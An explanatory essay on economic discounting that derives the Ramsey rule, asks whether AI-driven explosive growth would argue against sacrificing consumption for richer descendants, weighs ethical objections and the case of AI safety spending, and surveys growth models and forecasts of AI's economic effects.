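# Explosive AI-driven growth and the case against sacrificing for richer descendants

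## The Ramsey rule and very fast growth

Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. Governments discount when they decide whether a flood barrier or a cut in carbon emissions is worth its price, since the costs come at once and the benefits come over decades. One reason to discount is economic growth. If people forty years from now will be much richer than people today, an extra dollar will do less for them than for somebody now, and moving a dollar from the present to them makes a poorer person pay for a richer one. Economists usually use a formula called the Ramsey rule to calculate how much to discount for this reason.

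Consumption in the western world typically doubled every 35 years over the last century, according to Gollier (2024) in *Discounting*. At that growth rate, about 2 percent a year, the Ramsey rule gives discount rates of a few percent. If AI raised growth to 10 percent a year or more, the same rule could easily give discount rates above 20 percent, and most sacrifices for later people would look like very bad investments. Growth that fast is called explosive here, though some writers reserve the word for 30 percent or more, and how likely it is is a separate question. Whether the conclusion about sacrifices extends to money spent on preventing a catastrophe caused by AI depends on what the formula measures, so the formula is worth building up step by step.

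### Consumption, wellbeing and two kinds of discounting

In this literature, consumption is a single number that covers everything people use or enjoy. Greaves explains in *Discounting for climate change* (published in a journal as *Discounting for Public Policy*, 2017) that economists count goods with a market price, such as rice and books, and add some without one, such as clean air and safety, at an estimated price. Using a single number is harmless in principle, but the size of any discount rate depends somewhat on how economists construct that number.

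In economics, utility is the wellbeing a person gets from consumption. Marginal utility is the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption, and it falls as consumption rises. An extra hundred dollars a month can change a poor family's life but go unnoticed by a rich one.

Now suppose somebody can give up some consumption today in order to secure exactly one extra unit t years from now. The discount factor, R(t), is the largest sacrifice that would be worth making. If R(20) is 0.4, one should pay up to 0.4 units today for a unit in twenty years and refuse to pay more. The discount rate, r, is the yearly speed at which this factor shrinks. When the rate is constant,

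R(t) = e^(−rt).

Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, describes the discount rate in terms of how much extra consumption tomorrow society would demand for giving up one unit today. If society would demand 1.05 units, the rate is 5 percent.

Distinguishing the discount factor from the discount rate matters because small differences in the rate become large differences in the factor over time. After a hundred years, the factor is 0.37 at a rate of 1 percent and 0.05 at 3 percent. Gollier calculates that at 5 percent, a benefit of 100 is worth 95.24 today if it arrives in one year and 0.76 if it arrives in a century.

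A more important distinction is between discounting *wellbeing* and discounting *consumption*. A person might give next year's wellbeing less weight than this year's merely because it comes later. Economists call this pure time preference and often write it δ. There can be other reasons to give next year's consumption less weight, above all that people will have more of it. The philosopher Toby Ord describes pure time preference as the discounting that remains after accounting for people being richer later and for the chance that the benefit, or the society itself, will not exist.

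The distinction between discounting money and discounting utility goes back to Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). Ramsey observed that anyone who can borrow and lend at a given interest rate must discount money at that rate, since they can always swap a pound now for a pound plus interest next year. Their discount rate for utility may be quite different, because the utility of an extra pound changes with their spending.

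### Deriving the rule

The derivation starts from a way of adding up wellbeing over time:

V = ∫ e^(−δt) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt.

Here c(t) is consumption per person in year t, u(c) is the wellbeing it brings, and N(t) is the number of people alive. The term e^(−δt) shrinks later wellbeing at the rate δ, and equals one when δ is zero. The sum assumes that everyone alive in a given year is equally rich, a simplification that Greaves considers far from harmless. It also takes the number of future people as given, as Ramsey did (*Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019). The philosopher Derek Parfit later called comparisons between outcomes with the same number of people "Same Numbers Choices".

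For u the standard choice is

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η),

where η is a constant (for η = 1 the logarithm of c takes its place). Marginal utility is then simply c^(−η). Greaves is frank that economists assume this shape because it makes the mathematics easy. Nothing guarantees that η stays the same from poverty to great wealth.

Add one unit of consumption in year t and share it among the N(t) people alive. Each receives 1/N(t) of a unit, each gains a little wellbeing, and the gains sum to the marginal utility c(t)^(−η), so that population cancels out. From today's standpoint this counts for e^(−δt) · c(t)^(−η). A unit of consumption today counts for c(0)^(−η). The discount factor is the ratio of these two values:

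R(t) = e^(−δt) · (c(t)/c(0))^(−η).

If consumption per person grows steadily at the rate g, then c(t)/c(0) = e^(gt), and

R(t) = e^(−δt) · e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t).

Setting this beside R(t) = e^(−rt) gives the Ramsey rule:

**r = δ + ηg.**

Consumption counts for less over time for two reasons, and their effects add. Wellbeing itself may count for less later, at the rate δ. People also grow richer at the rate g, so each extra unit of consumption brings them less wellbeing. When consumption rises by one percent, the value of an extra unit falls by η percent. If η is 1, a person with twice as much gets half as much wellbeing from the next dollar, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. When consumption shrinks, the growth term ηg turns negative, and an extra unit for the poorer people of the future can count for more than a unit now.

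Gollier illustrates η with an example in which Croesus consumes twice as much as John, and a policy takes one dollar from John to give x dollars to Croesus. An impartial person who would accept the policy only if x is at least four has an η of 2. If John lives today and Croesus lives 35 years from now in an economy that grows at 2 percent a year, an investment for Croesus's benefit must turn each of John's dollars into four. That is a return of 4 percent a year, which is what the rule gives with δ at zero.

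The formula r = δ + ηg is a later form of a condition Ramsey derived when he asked how much of its income a nation should save. On the best path, he found, the marginal utility of consumption falls each year at a rate equal to the interest rate minus the rate at which people discount utility. If marginal utility is c^(−η), this condition becomes r = δ + ηg, where r is the interest rate. In an essay on AI, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) read the rule this way, as a prediction that real interest rates are higher when people expect faster growth. When the rule is used for valuation, r is instead the lowest return at which a small sacrifice does not reduce total wellbeing. Economists call this the social time preference rate. It equals the return on investment if society already saves the right amount, but otherwise the two can differ.

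### Twenty years of growth

The following table covers twenty years of consumption growth at three different rates, using δ = 1 percent and η = 2 as illustrative values.

| Growth per year (g) | Discount rate (r) | Consumption after 20 years (today = 1) | Weight of an extra unit then (today = 1) | Units needed then to repay one unit now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 1.5 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 21% | 7.4 | 0.015 | 67 |
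| 30% | 61% | about 400 | 0.000005 | about 200,000 |

In the first row, a project that costs one unit now has to return a little under three units in twenty years, which is demanding, but plenty of projects manage it. In the second row, it has to return 67 units. In the last row, hardly any ordinary investment for people twenty years ahead could return enough, because those people are 400 times richer and, with η at 2, an extra unit is worth 160,000 times less to them.

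Pure time preference contributes almost nothing to the rates in the lower rows. If δ is zero, the three rates become 4, 20 and 60 percent, and the weights become 0.45, 0.018 and 0.000006. Someone who agrees with Ramsey that favouring earlier wellbeing over later is "ethically indefensible" still arrives at a discount rate of 20 percent if growth is 10 percent and η is 2. Someone can therefore use a very high discount rate while caring about future people exactly as much as about anyone else, because they expect those people to be very rich.

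The value of η matters much more. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) reports values from work on climate damages, δ = 0.2 percent and η = 1.24, calibrated to a near-term discount rate of 2 percent. With growth of 10 percent, these values give a discount rate of 12.6 percent and a weight after twenty years of 0.08, compared with 0.015 in the table. Both weights are low, but they differ by a factor of about five.

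The figures in the table assume continuous compounding, in which growth builds on itself at every moment. Gollier prefers this convention, which makes little difference at 2 percent growth but matters at 30 percent. If consumption instead rose by 30 percent once a year, it would reach 190 times today's level after twenty years, and the weight of an extra unit would be 0.00002. That is four times the figure in the table, but still close to zero.

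The rule also applies when growth is uneven. The same 2025 paper recalculates the discount rate for every year from that year's growth. Under the formula for R(t), only the ratio of later to present consumption matters, apart from δ. Ten years of growth at 20 percent followed by ten years of stagnation leave people 7.4 times as rich, just as twenty years at 10 percent do, so the weight in year twenty is the same. The weight in year five is lower on the first path, because people are already richer by then. A short burst of explosive growth lowers the weight of everything after it, while a benefit that arrives before the burst keeps nearly all of its value.

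### Small changes, and changes in consumption

The derivation added a single unit to an otherwise unchanged economy. The rule is exact for changes that small but can be badly wrong for large ones. With η = 2 again, u(c) = −1/c. (The minus sign is harmless, since only differences in utility matter.) Suppose people in twenty years have 7.4 times today's consumption, and a disaster would take away nine tenths of it. Multiplying the lost units by their marginal utility gives a loss of 0.12. Subtracting the two levels of utility gives 1.2, ten times as much, because the last units lost are worth far more than the first. The marginal calculation also overstates large gains. Doubling those people's consumption would bring them half the utility it suggests. The same problem arises in the present, where giving up half of one's consumption hurts twice as much as the rule implies.

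*What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* concludes that the growth part of the discount rate is appropriate only for very small changes in individual wealth, and that most of the disputed intergenerational cases involve larger changes. Greaves is less pessimistic. She argues that, under plausible assumptions, a marginal calculation still shows whether a plan does too much or too little for the future, though not by how much. That is usually enough for a modest tax or a single public project. Comparing two very different futures requires evaluating the whole sum V for each.

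The rule also applies only to consumption. Greaves explains that to discount a future benefit of another kind, we must first convert it into the amount of consumption it will be worth to people *at that time*, then discount that amount. It is easy to mistakenly use what the benefit is worth to people today, which may matter little when growth is slow but can completely change the answer when growth is explosive.

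Suppose a treatment will cure a headache in twenty years, and the headache will be as unpleasant then as it would be now. If growth is 10 percent, δ is 1 percent and η is 2, people will be 7.4 times richer by then. An extra unit of consumption will matter about 1/55 as much to them, so they would give up 55 times as much consumption for the same relief. Multiplying 55 by the consumption discount factor of 0.015 gives the future cure about 0.82 of the value of the same cure today. Discounting wellbeing directly at 1 percent a year for twenty years gives the same result, so growth doesn't affect it. Valuing the future cure at what people would pay for relief today gives only 0.015, which is too low by a factor of 55.

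Gollier's shortcut for such cases is to discount the good's value today at r − x, where x is the percentage by which its value, measured in consumption, rises each year. For the headache, that is 21 − 20, or 1 percent. He has in mind ecosystem services, which may become scarcer while manufactured goods multiply. Their discount rate could even be negative. But if people can replace a lost service with something that growth makes cheap, its value need not rise, and its discount rate is then the same as for ordinary consumption.

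## The argument against giving up consumption for richer descendants

Saving for posterity has long struck some economists as a way of taking from the poor to give to the rich. If AI made consumption grow by 10 percent a year, the gap between the people who pay and the people who receive would open within a couple of decades, and the complaint would become much stronger. It can be set out as an argument in six steps:

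1. People in the future will be far richer than people today.
2. An extra unit of consumption brings less wellbeing to a rich person than to a poor one.
3. The sacrifice in question gives those richer people extra consumption.
4. People today, who are poorer, pay for it by consuming less.
5. So the sacrifice raises total wellbeing only if it earns a higher yearly return than the Ramsey rate, δ + ηg.
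6. When growth is explosive, very few sacrifices earn that much.

If all of this is true, people today should refuse most sacrifices that would make richer descendants richer still. This conclusion applies only to projects that move consumption from people now to people later. A project that requires a sacrifice today but achieves something else, such as keeping people alive, needs a separate valuation.

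### An old complaint about saving

In 1964 the American economist Gordon Tullock answered the charge that discounting is unfair to later generations by pointing out that they would be wealthier than his own. William Baumol made much the same point in 1968. In *The Reality of Redistribution*, Tullock (1997) considered the effect on the poor. He discussed development economists who wanted poor countries to tax the present generation and invest the proceeds. Most of the money came from farmers, the poorest people there were. Even if the policy had worked as intended, the gains would have gone to people who counted as poor only by the higher standards of their own time.

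Tullock also gives an opposite example, in which a government taxes the richest four fifths of the population to raise the incomes of the poorest fifth by half, and growth falls from 5 percent a year to 3. The poor gain at first, but by his reckoning they have less after fifteen years than they would have had without the transfer (his growth rates put this point nearer twenty years). By then they are more than twice as rich as they were at the start, so the policy has helped very poor people at the expense of less poor ones. If the same transfer slowed growth from 12 percent to 10, the poor would again start to lose out after about twenty years, but they would by then be more than ten times as rich. Tullock did not think this settled the matter, because the people who eventually lose have no vote.

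*The Ramsey Rule*, a chapter on the formula, presents the transfer from poorer to wealthier people as the main argument for a positive discount rate. The economist Kenneth Arrow considered the growth term fairly uncontroversial. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995), he was more troubled by how much people would still have to sacrifice after allowing for growth. He used a model that Ramsey had already solved, in which each unit of capital yields α units of output a year, society can either consume the output or add it to capital, and δ is zero. If η is above one, the best policy is to save a share 1/η of all income. Arrow reported estimates of η of 1.5 or less, which implies saving at least two thirds. He called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation" and concluded that δ must be above zero, tentatively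 at about 1 percent.

This looks like a counterexample to the argument against sacrifice. In the model everybody's descendants are richer, and for high values of α they are enormously richer, yet people should still save most of their income, because the best share to save does not depend on α. On the best path, consumption grows at α/η a year, so the Ramsey rate, ηg, equals α. Saving makes the descendants rich, and the return on saving is just high enough to justify it. If η were 2 and capital returned 20 percent a year, a society would do best to save half its income and grow at 10 percent.

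So fast growth is a reason against extra saving only when an extra unit saved earns less than the Ramsey rate. That could easily happen if consumption grew mainly for reasons other than saving, such as software that kept improving however much people saved, while additional capital earned an ordinary return.

### A farmer in 1750

It seems absurd to say that a farmer in 1750 should have eaten less so that we could consume a little more. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, gives a similar example, in which one loaf of bread might have been worth more to the average fifteenth-century European than many loaves are to a European today.

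Suppose, for illustration, that we consume twenty times as much as the farmer did. If η is 2 and δ is zero, a loaf mattered 400 times as much to him as it does to us, so giving one up was worthwhile only if it gave us more than 400 loaves.

That is less prohibitive than it sounds, because 275 years is a long time for an investment to grow. A return of 2.2 percent a year would turn one loaf into 400, and 3 percent would turn it into about 3,400. On paper, then, perhaps the farmer should have gone hungry. The arithmetic alone does not support the intuition that he shouldn't have, and much of that intuition's force must come from doubting that anything he put aside would still be growing today.

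There are good reasons to doubt that wealth saved today would keep compounding for distant descendants. In *Caring about the Distant Future*, Cowen considers a theft of $1,000 in 1850. At 7 percent interest, the debt would have grown to roughly $35 million by 2005, but the victim's descendants would probably not have been multimillionaires without the theft. Part of the reason, as Arrow describes, is that no generation controls what the next one does. The victim's children could have spent whatever he left them.

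Explosive growth puts the giver in a much worse position than the farmer, because the sacrifice has less time to grow. At 10 percent a year, consumption rises twentyfold in 30 years instead of 275. The giver is as poor relative to the receiver as the farmer was relative to us, so the sacrifice still has to return 400 units for one, but doing so within 30 years requires a return of 20 percent a year.

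### Endowments, public debt and national saving

An endowment is the cleanest modern case. Suppose a foundation receives 100 million dollars and invests it for twenty years, so that people can consume more at the end. If it earns 5 percent a year after inflation, it will have 272 million to hand out. With growth of 2 percent, δ at 1 percent and η at 2, the Ramsey rate is also 5 percent, and the foundation exactly breaks even. With growth of 10 percent the Ramsey rate is 21 percent, and the gift is worth, in millions of today's dollars,

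100 × e^(0.05 × 20) × e^(−0.21 × 20) = 100 × e^(−3.2) ≈ 4.

The foundation would have done about 25 times as much good by immediately giving the money to people with average consumption. Using the milder values from the work on climate damages, with δ at 0.2 percent and η at 1.24, raises the figure from 4 million to 22 million, but giving the money away immediately would still have done more good.

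The assumed 5 percent return is the weak point in this calculation. Returns might well rise in an economy that grew so fast, and at 21 percent the foundation would break even again. An endowment that pays out every year also does better than one that waits, because some of the money reaches people before they are much richer. The calculation applies only to endowments meant to raise consumption, whereas a medical research fund has to be judged by what its research achieves.

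Paying down public debt works similarly. If a government taxes people 100 dollars more this year and retires bonds that pay 2 percent real interest, taxpayers will owe 149 dollars less in twenty years than they otherwise would. With growth of 10 percent, this relief is worth about 2 dollars today. The example assumes that the taxpayers cut their consumption and that the former bondholders reinvest what they receive. If the taxpayers draw on their savings instead, very little consumption moves from the present to the future, so there is little to object to. A government may also want low debt so that it can borrow in an emergency, rather than to make later taxpayers richer.

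The same test applies to compulsory pension contributions, taxes on spending and other ways of raising national saving. They make people consume less now so that the country will have more capital later. In Arrow's model, faster growth does not by itself mean that saving should collapse, because a country whose new factories and data centres earned 21 percent would have no reason to stop building them. But an additional unit of saving that earned 8 or 10 percent, an excellent return by ordinary standards, would fall far short of 21 percent.

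### When the beneficiaries are poor

In *Intergenerational Discounting* (1995), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that cutting emissions to limit climate change is a form of income redistribution, and that we rarely choose to redistribute from less well-off people to better-off ones. He considered impatience irrelevant here because it concerns postponing one's own consumption.

But Schelling wrote in the same article that the rich of his day would pay and the descendants of the poor would benefit. Those descendants would be much better off than their ancestors but probably still poorer than the countries that had paid. In *Intergenerational and International Discounting*, Schelling (2000) again expected rich countries to bear the costs, for at least the first fifty years. In that case the transfer would go from rich to poor, and a higher η would be a reason to do more.

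Suppose a taxpayer consumes 40,000 dollars a year and a person in a poor country consumes 4,000. If the poor country grows at 2 percent a year, each person there will consume about 10,900 dollars a year in fifty years. With η at 2 and δ at zero, an extra dollar will then do between 13 and 14 times as much good for them as it does for the taxpayer today.

Schelling also concluded that if cutting emissions is foreign aid, it has to compete with other foreign aid, including aid to people who are very poor now. In the example, a dollar does 100 times as much good for the poor person today as for the taxpayer. A climate project would have to deliver more than seven dollars in fifty years to match one dollar of direct aid.

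Whether the reversal matters for policy depends on who suffers the damage. Budolfson, Dennig and colleagues, in *The Comparative Importance for Optimal Climate Policy of Discounting, Inequalities, and Catastrophes*, studied this with a climate model that divides each region of the world into fifths by income. They illustrate the main variable, how losses vary with income, using two equally large groups that consume $4,000 and $40,000 per person. If climate damage destroys 5 percent of total consumption and losses are proportional to consumption, the poorer group loses $200 per person. If losses are inversely proportional, it loses $2,000 per person, half its consumption.

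In the proportional case, a higher η lowered the best carbon tax in the model, as the Ramsey rule suggests. When the poor lost a larger share, a higher η could raise the tax, because it gave more weight to people the damage had left badly off. But this depended on the rate of pure time preference, δ, and when δ was zero the ordinary Ramsey effect seemed to be stronger. Budolfson and colleagues therefore found Schelling's reversal only under particular conditions.

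If poor countries shared in explosive growth, the reversal would soon end. At 10 percent a year, people who now consume 4,000 dollars would pass the taxpayer's 40,000 in 23 years and consume nearly 600,000 after fifty. If they did not share in the growth, the reversal would last, and the world's average growth rate would be the wrong one for valuing anything done for them.

### Ethical objections

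Cowen objects to including the wealth of later people in a discount rate. He argues that wealth is no reason to give anybody's wellbeing less weight. If rich people gain less from extra consumption, we can account for that with explicit distributional weights that don't depend on time. Tarsney illustrates the problem with using time as a stand-in for wealth. A donor can give a unit of consumption to a person fifty years from now or to a person a hundred years from now, each of whom has half the donor's consumption. With η at 1, either gift does twice as much good as the donor consuming the unit. Yet the same benefit corresponds to a discount rate of −1.4 percent a year for the first gift and −0.7 percent for the second.

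This is a sound objection to how the calculation is done, but it does not change the answer for the foundation in the earlier example. As long as everyone alive in a given year consumes the same amount, the growth term in the Ramsey rule is a distributional weight, so applying the weight directly gives the same result.

When consumption is unequal, the value of a future unit of consumption can depend on who receives it. Suppose that after twenty years of growth at 10 percent, nine tenths of people are 7.4 times as rich as today and the remaining tenth have gained nothing. With δ at 1 percent and η at 2, a unit shared equally among everybody is worth 0.095 units today, about six times what it would be worth if it went only to the richer group. A unit that goes only to the poor tenth is worth 0.82. The argument is therefore strong against a general fund for the people of 2046 but very weak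 against a fund that reaches only those who have gained nothing from growth.

Tarsney also notes that people who apply this reasoning to future generations are seldom eager to apply it to people alive today. With η at 2, taking a dollar from one person to help another with a tenth of the consumption raises total wellbeing even if 98 cents are lost in the transfer. Few defenders of high discount rates call for transfers on the scale this implies. They could accept such transfers or, as Tarsney allows, argue that governments have special responsibilities to their own citizens. Neither response strengthens the case for enriching wealthy descendants. The objection does affect what a rich person may do with the money she doesn't save, since spending it on herself will often do much less good than giving it to somebody poor.

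John Rawls treated saving between generations as a question of justice rather than of total wellbeing, and he rejected pure time preference. On his principle of just saving, each generation should pass on enough for its successors to establish and preserve just institutions, such as working courts. Once those institutions are secure, it has no duty to make its successors richer. For ordinary consumption, this principle and the argument from wealth reach much the same conclusion, since descendants with working courts and several times our income have no claim on us for more income. But the duty to pass on working courts remains just as strong if our descendants will be rich.

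A related objection distinguishes failing to help people from harming them. Tarsney's example is that a country may have no duty to relieve a famine abroad but must certainly not cause one for its own economic gain. If so, the wealth of later people may excuse us from giving them presents but not from damaging what would otherwise be theirs. Mogensen (2019), in *'The only ethical argument for positive δ'?*, points out a difficulty with this distinction. Large policies change who is born, so in a few centuries there may be nobody alive who would have existed under a different policy, and on some accounts the policy cannot have harmed the people who do exist. The difficulty matters much less over twenty years, since most of the people who will be alive then are alive already.

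Other philosophers defend favouring nearer generations whether or not later ones are richer. Mogensen compares this to partiality within families. We may care more about our children than our grandchildren, and more about our grandchildren than their grandchildren, without thinking that later generations have lower moral status. Similarly, he can care most about his wife without thinking less of everybody else. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, goes further and argues that nearness in time by itself strengthens some duties. He imagines a person in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. The first will kill 5,000 people in five days and the second 6,000 in seventy years. Many of the people he asked thought she should stop the first.

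If these views are right, they give us another reason to refuse sacrifices for later people, but this reason adds little when growth is explosive. Arrow's tentative 1 percent for δ accounts for one point of a 21 percent discount rate. In his savings model, with η at 1.5, it lowers the best saving rate from 67 percent to 53 percent when capital returns 5 percent, but only to 63 percent when capital returns 20 percent. Tarsney doubts that partiality supports a yearly rate at all. Partiality towards people alive today may allow us to give everyone else somewhat less weight, but it gives us no reason to give people two hundred years from now less weight than people one hundred years from now. Similarly, in Arrow's own account each generation favours itself and treats all later ones alike.

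Partiality reduces the weight of later people's wellbeing, and therefore of their pains and deaths, whereas the argument about wealth reduces only the weight of giving them more to consume.

### The premises that safety spending puts in question

Safety spending, like an endowment, requires people to give up consumption now for a later benefit. If it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone, the main benefit is that people go on living, including many who are alive today. The premise that the sacrifice gives richer people extra consumption is then false, or true only of a by-product. If the farmer of 1750 had eaten less to keep a plague out of his village, our wealth would have been no argument against his sacrifice, and his neighbours would have been the first to benefit.

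The premise that later people will be far richer also depends on the catastrophe not happening. Arrow remarked that at a discount rate of 10 percent nobody would take much interest in cutting emissions "unless a catastrophe is predicted".

Governments could also borrow to fund safety and leave richer future taxpayers to repay the debt, which makes it less clear that the poorer generation pays. Whether safety spending earns a high enough return depends on how much risk each dollar removes and how soon the danger arrives, and we can't infer either from the growth rate.

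Safety spending is no reason to doubt that extra consumption is worth less to the rich. A safety project that only made people slightly richer in twenty years would have to earn 21 percent a year, just as the foundation would.

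## How likely growth of ten percent a year is

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electric light, engines, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) starts from this record and still considers it quite possible that AI will make growth accelerate. But a small acceleration would not be enough for the argument against sacrifice, which depends on growth of 10 percent a year, five times the historical rate.

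### How automation could feed on itself

Earlier machines needed people to work with them. A mill that doubles its looms but not its weavers gets less than twice the cloth, so investment alone eventually stops making a country richer. Now suppose that machines can do every task, including building other machines. Twice as many machines then produce twice as much, and part of what they produce is more machines. If each unit of capital yields q units of output a year, a share s of output goes into new capital, and a share d of existing capital wears out, output grows each year at the rate

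s·q − d.

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) takes values for such an economy from a 2024 paper by the economists Korinek and Suh. With q at 0.5, s at 56 percent and d at 10 percent, growth is 18 percent a year. If the same economy invested only 25 percent of its output, it would grow at 2.5 percent, even with everything automated. Latham-Proença treats 18 percent as a benchmark rather than a forecast, because he has no credible estimate of q for an economy of robots, mines and data centres.

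People in Korinek and Suh's model invest so much because capital earns 40 percent a year after depreciation. The Ramsey rate in the model is also 40 percent (δ is 4 percent and η is 2), so saving is worthwhile no matter how rich the descendants become, as in Arrow's model.

Research can add a second feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, better machines raise output, and higher output pays for more research. So far this loop has been too weak to make growth accelerate, because ideas get harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) quotes an estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth constant. But if AI systems could do the research, the number of researchers could double much faster.

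When the feedback is strong enough, growth keeps accelerating. Suppose output first doubles in 20 years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings then take 20, 10, 5 years and so on, so infinitely many fit into 40 years. Economists call this a singularity. Output cannot actually become infinite, so something the model leaves out would have to stop the acceleration.

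*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. In its simple simulation, automating all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2026), a survey of growth models, concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, but that automating research might not.

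Davidson (2021) and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argued earlier that growth could reach 30 percent a year. The Foundation for American Innovation objected that such results depend heavily on returns to scale. If doubling the machines yields slightly less than double the output, growth from adding machines eventually fades, and if it yields slightly more, growth accelerates without limit. Erdil and Besiroglu had argued that new ideas could make up for fairly strong diminishing returns. The Foundation doubted that research by an almost unlimited number of AI systems would remain as productive as they assumed.

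### Tasks that machines cannot do

A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as one available in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. Jones calls such tasks weak links because they limit total output.

A standard formula for output captures this idea:

Y = (Σ ωᵢ · xᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

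Here xᵢ is the amount of task i done relative to today, and ωᵢ is the task's current share of spending. The number σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and when it is below one, every task is essential.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets σ at 0.5, which reduces the formula to Y = 1 / Σ(ωᵢ/xᵢ). Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy. If it became infinitely plentiful and nothing else changed, output would rise to 1/0.98 of its present level, a gain of 2 percent. If half of all tasks became infinitely plentiful, output would double, but with σ at 0.2 it would rise by only 19 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports the same figure from Jones for an AI that replaces all cognitive labour.

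These are one-time gains. Spread over twenty years, a doubling adds about 3.5 percentage points to yearly growth, and a 19 percent gain adds less than one. For growth to stay at 10 percent, machines have to keep taking over the tasks that hold everything else back.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the history of automation in American industries to estimate how fast AI might raise growth. In the March 2026 draft, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of automation in private business since 1950. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reads the fastest case as 13 percent growth by 2040 but predicts at least 30 percent by then, on the view that automation will come sooner.

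Latham-Proença's calculator gives growth of 7.7 percent if machines come to do half of the tasks people do now, and 12.1 percent if they do three quarters. By the same formula, growth reaches 10 percent when machines do about 64 percent of those tasks. These growth estimates are generous, because tasks substitute for one another more easily in his model than in Jones and Tonetti's.

At the other extreme, Acemoglu (2024) estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because most of the tasks it affects are of low value or hard to automate reliably. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, reviews this work alongside Restrepo's 2025 study of an economy in which machines can do most tasks, and describes the possible paths of output as "radically assumption-sensitive". Korinek co-authored both the paper with the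 six-year singularity and *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, in which faster research adds less than one percent to labour productivity by 2030. The second paper's model includes physical bottlenecks in research and leaves out some of the feedback, so Korinek and colleagues consider its estimate a likely lower bound.

Even complete automation would take time to spread. Latham-Proença allows 15 years, reasoning that software could change within a few years but power stations, factories and regulation would need about another decade. Land and natural resources may limit output after that.

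### What forecasters expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people to forecast the US economy under different assumptions about AI. The final sample contained 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

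Respondents considered three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030. Under slow progress, it is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Under moderate progress, it can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. Under rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. The descriptions covered what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, so respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly it would be used.

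The table gives each group's median forecast for yearly growth in total output, first accounting for their uncertainty about AI and then assuming rapid AI progress.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
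| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median comes near 10 percent, even in the late 2040s after rapid progress. The AI specialists came closest, typically giving growth an 80 percent chance of falling between 2.3 and 9.3 percent. When Karger and colleagues pooled the forecasts made under rapid progress, the chance of growth at 10 percent or above was at least a tenth for the specialists, but less than a tenth for economists in the late 2040s. Economists gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14 percent chance, so their figures imply a probability of at most about 1.4 percent that it happens and leads to explosive growth.

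Economists mostly explained these forecasts by slow adoption, citing the decades electrification and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars. According to the survey team's own summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

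Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth in 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, nearly twenty years after machines have overtaken people at most work. The growth models show that economists' forecast of 3.5 percent for that period depends on large and lasting bottlenecks, though economists may be right to expect them. Karger and colleagues found that respondents disagreed more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it would arrive, so faster progress in AI alone would not bring these forecasts close to 10 percent.

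According to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*, forecasters in late 2026 expected the US economy to grow by an ordinary 2.6 percent that year, and large banks predicted between 1.9 and 2.5 percent for 2027 as AI investment rose more slowly. Some technology executives have predicted much faster growth. Elon Musk wrote in December 2025 that double-digit growth would come within 12 to 18 months, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that 10 to 20 percent a year could be sustained. Musk's prediction is very unlikely to come true if the bank forecasts are sound. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates in 2023 showed no sign that bond investors expected explosive growth.

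Ordinary growth in 2026 is much weaker evidence about the 2030s. Korinek and colleagues, whose paper Anthropic's research institute published, describe three scenarios up to 2030 but don't give them probabilities. In the most extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year. Nearly all the differences between the scenarios appear after 2027, so even the most extreme one is consistent with ordinary growth in 2026.

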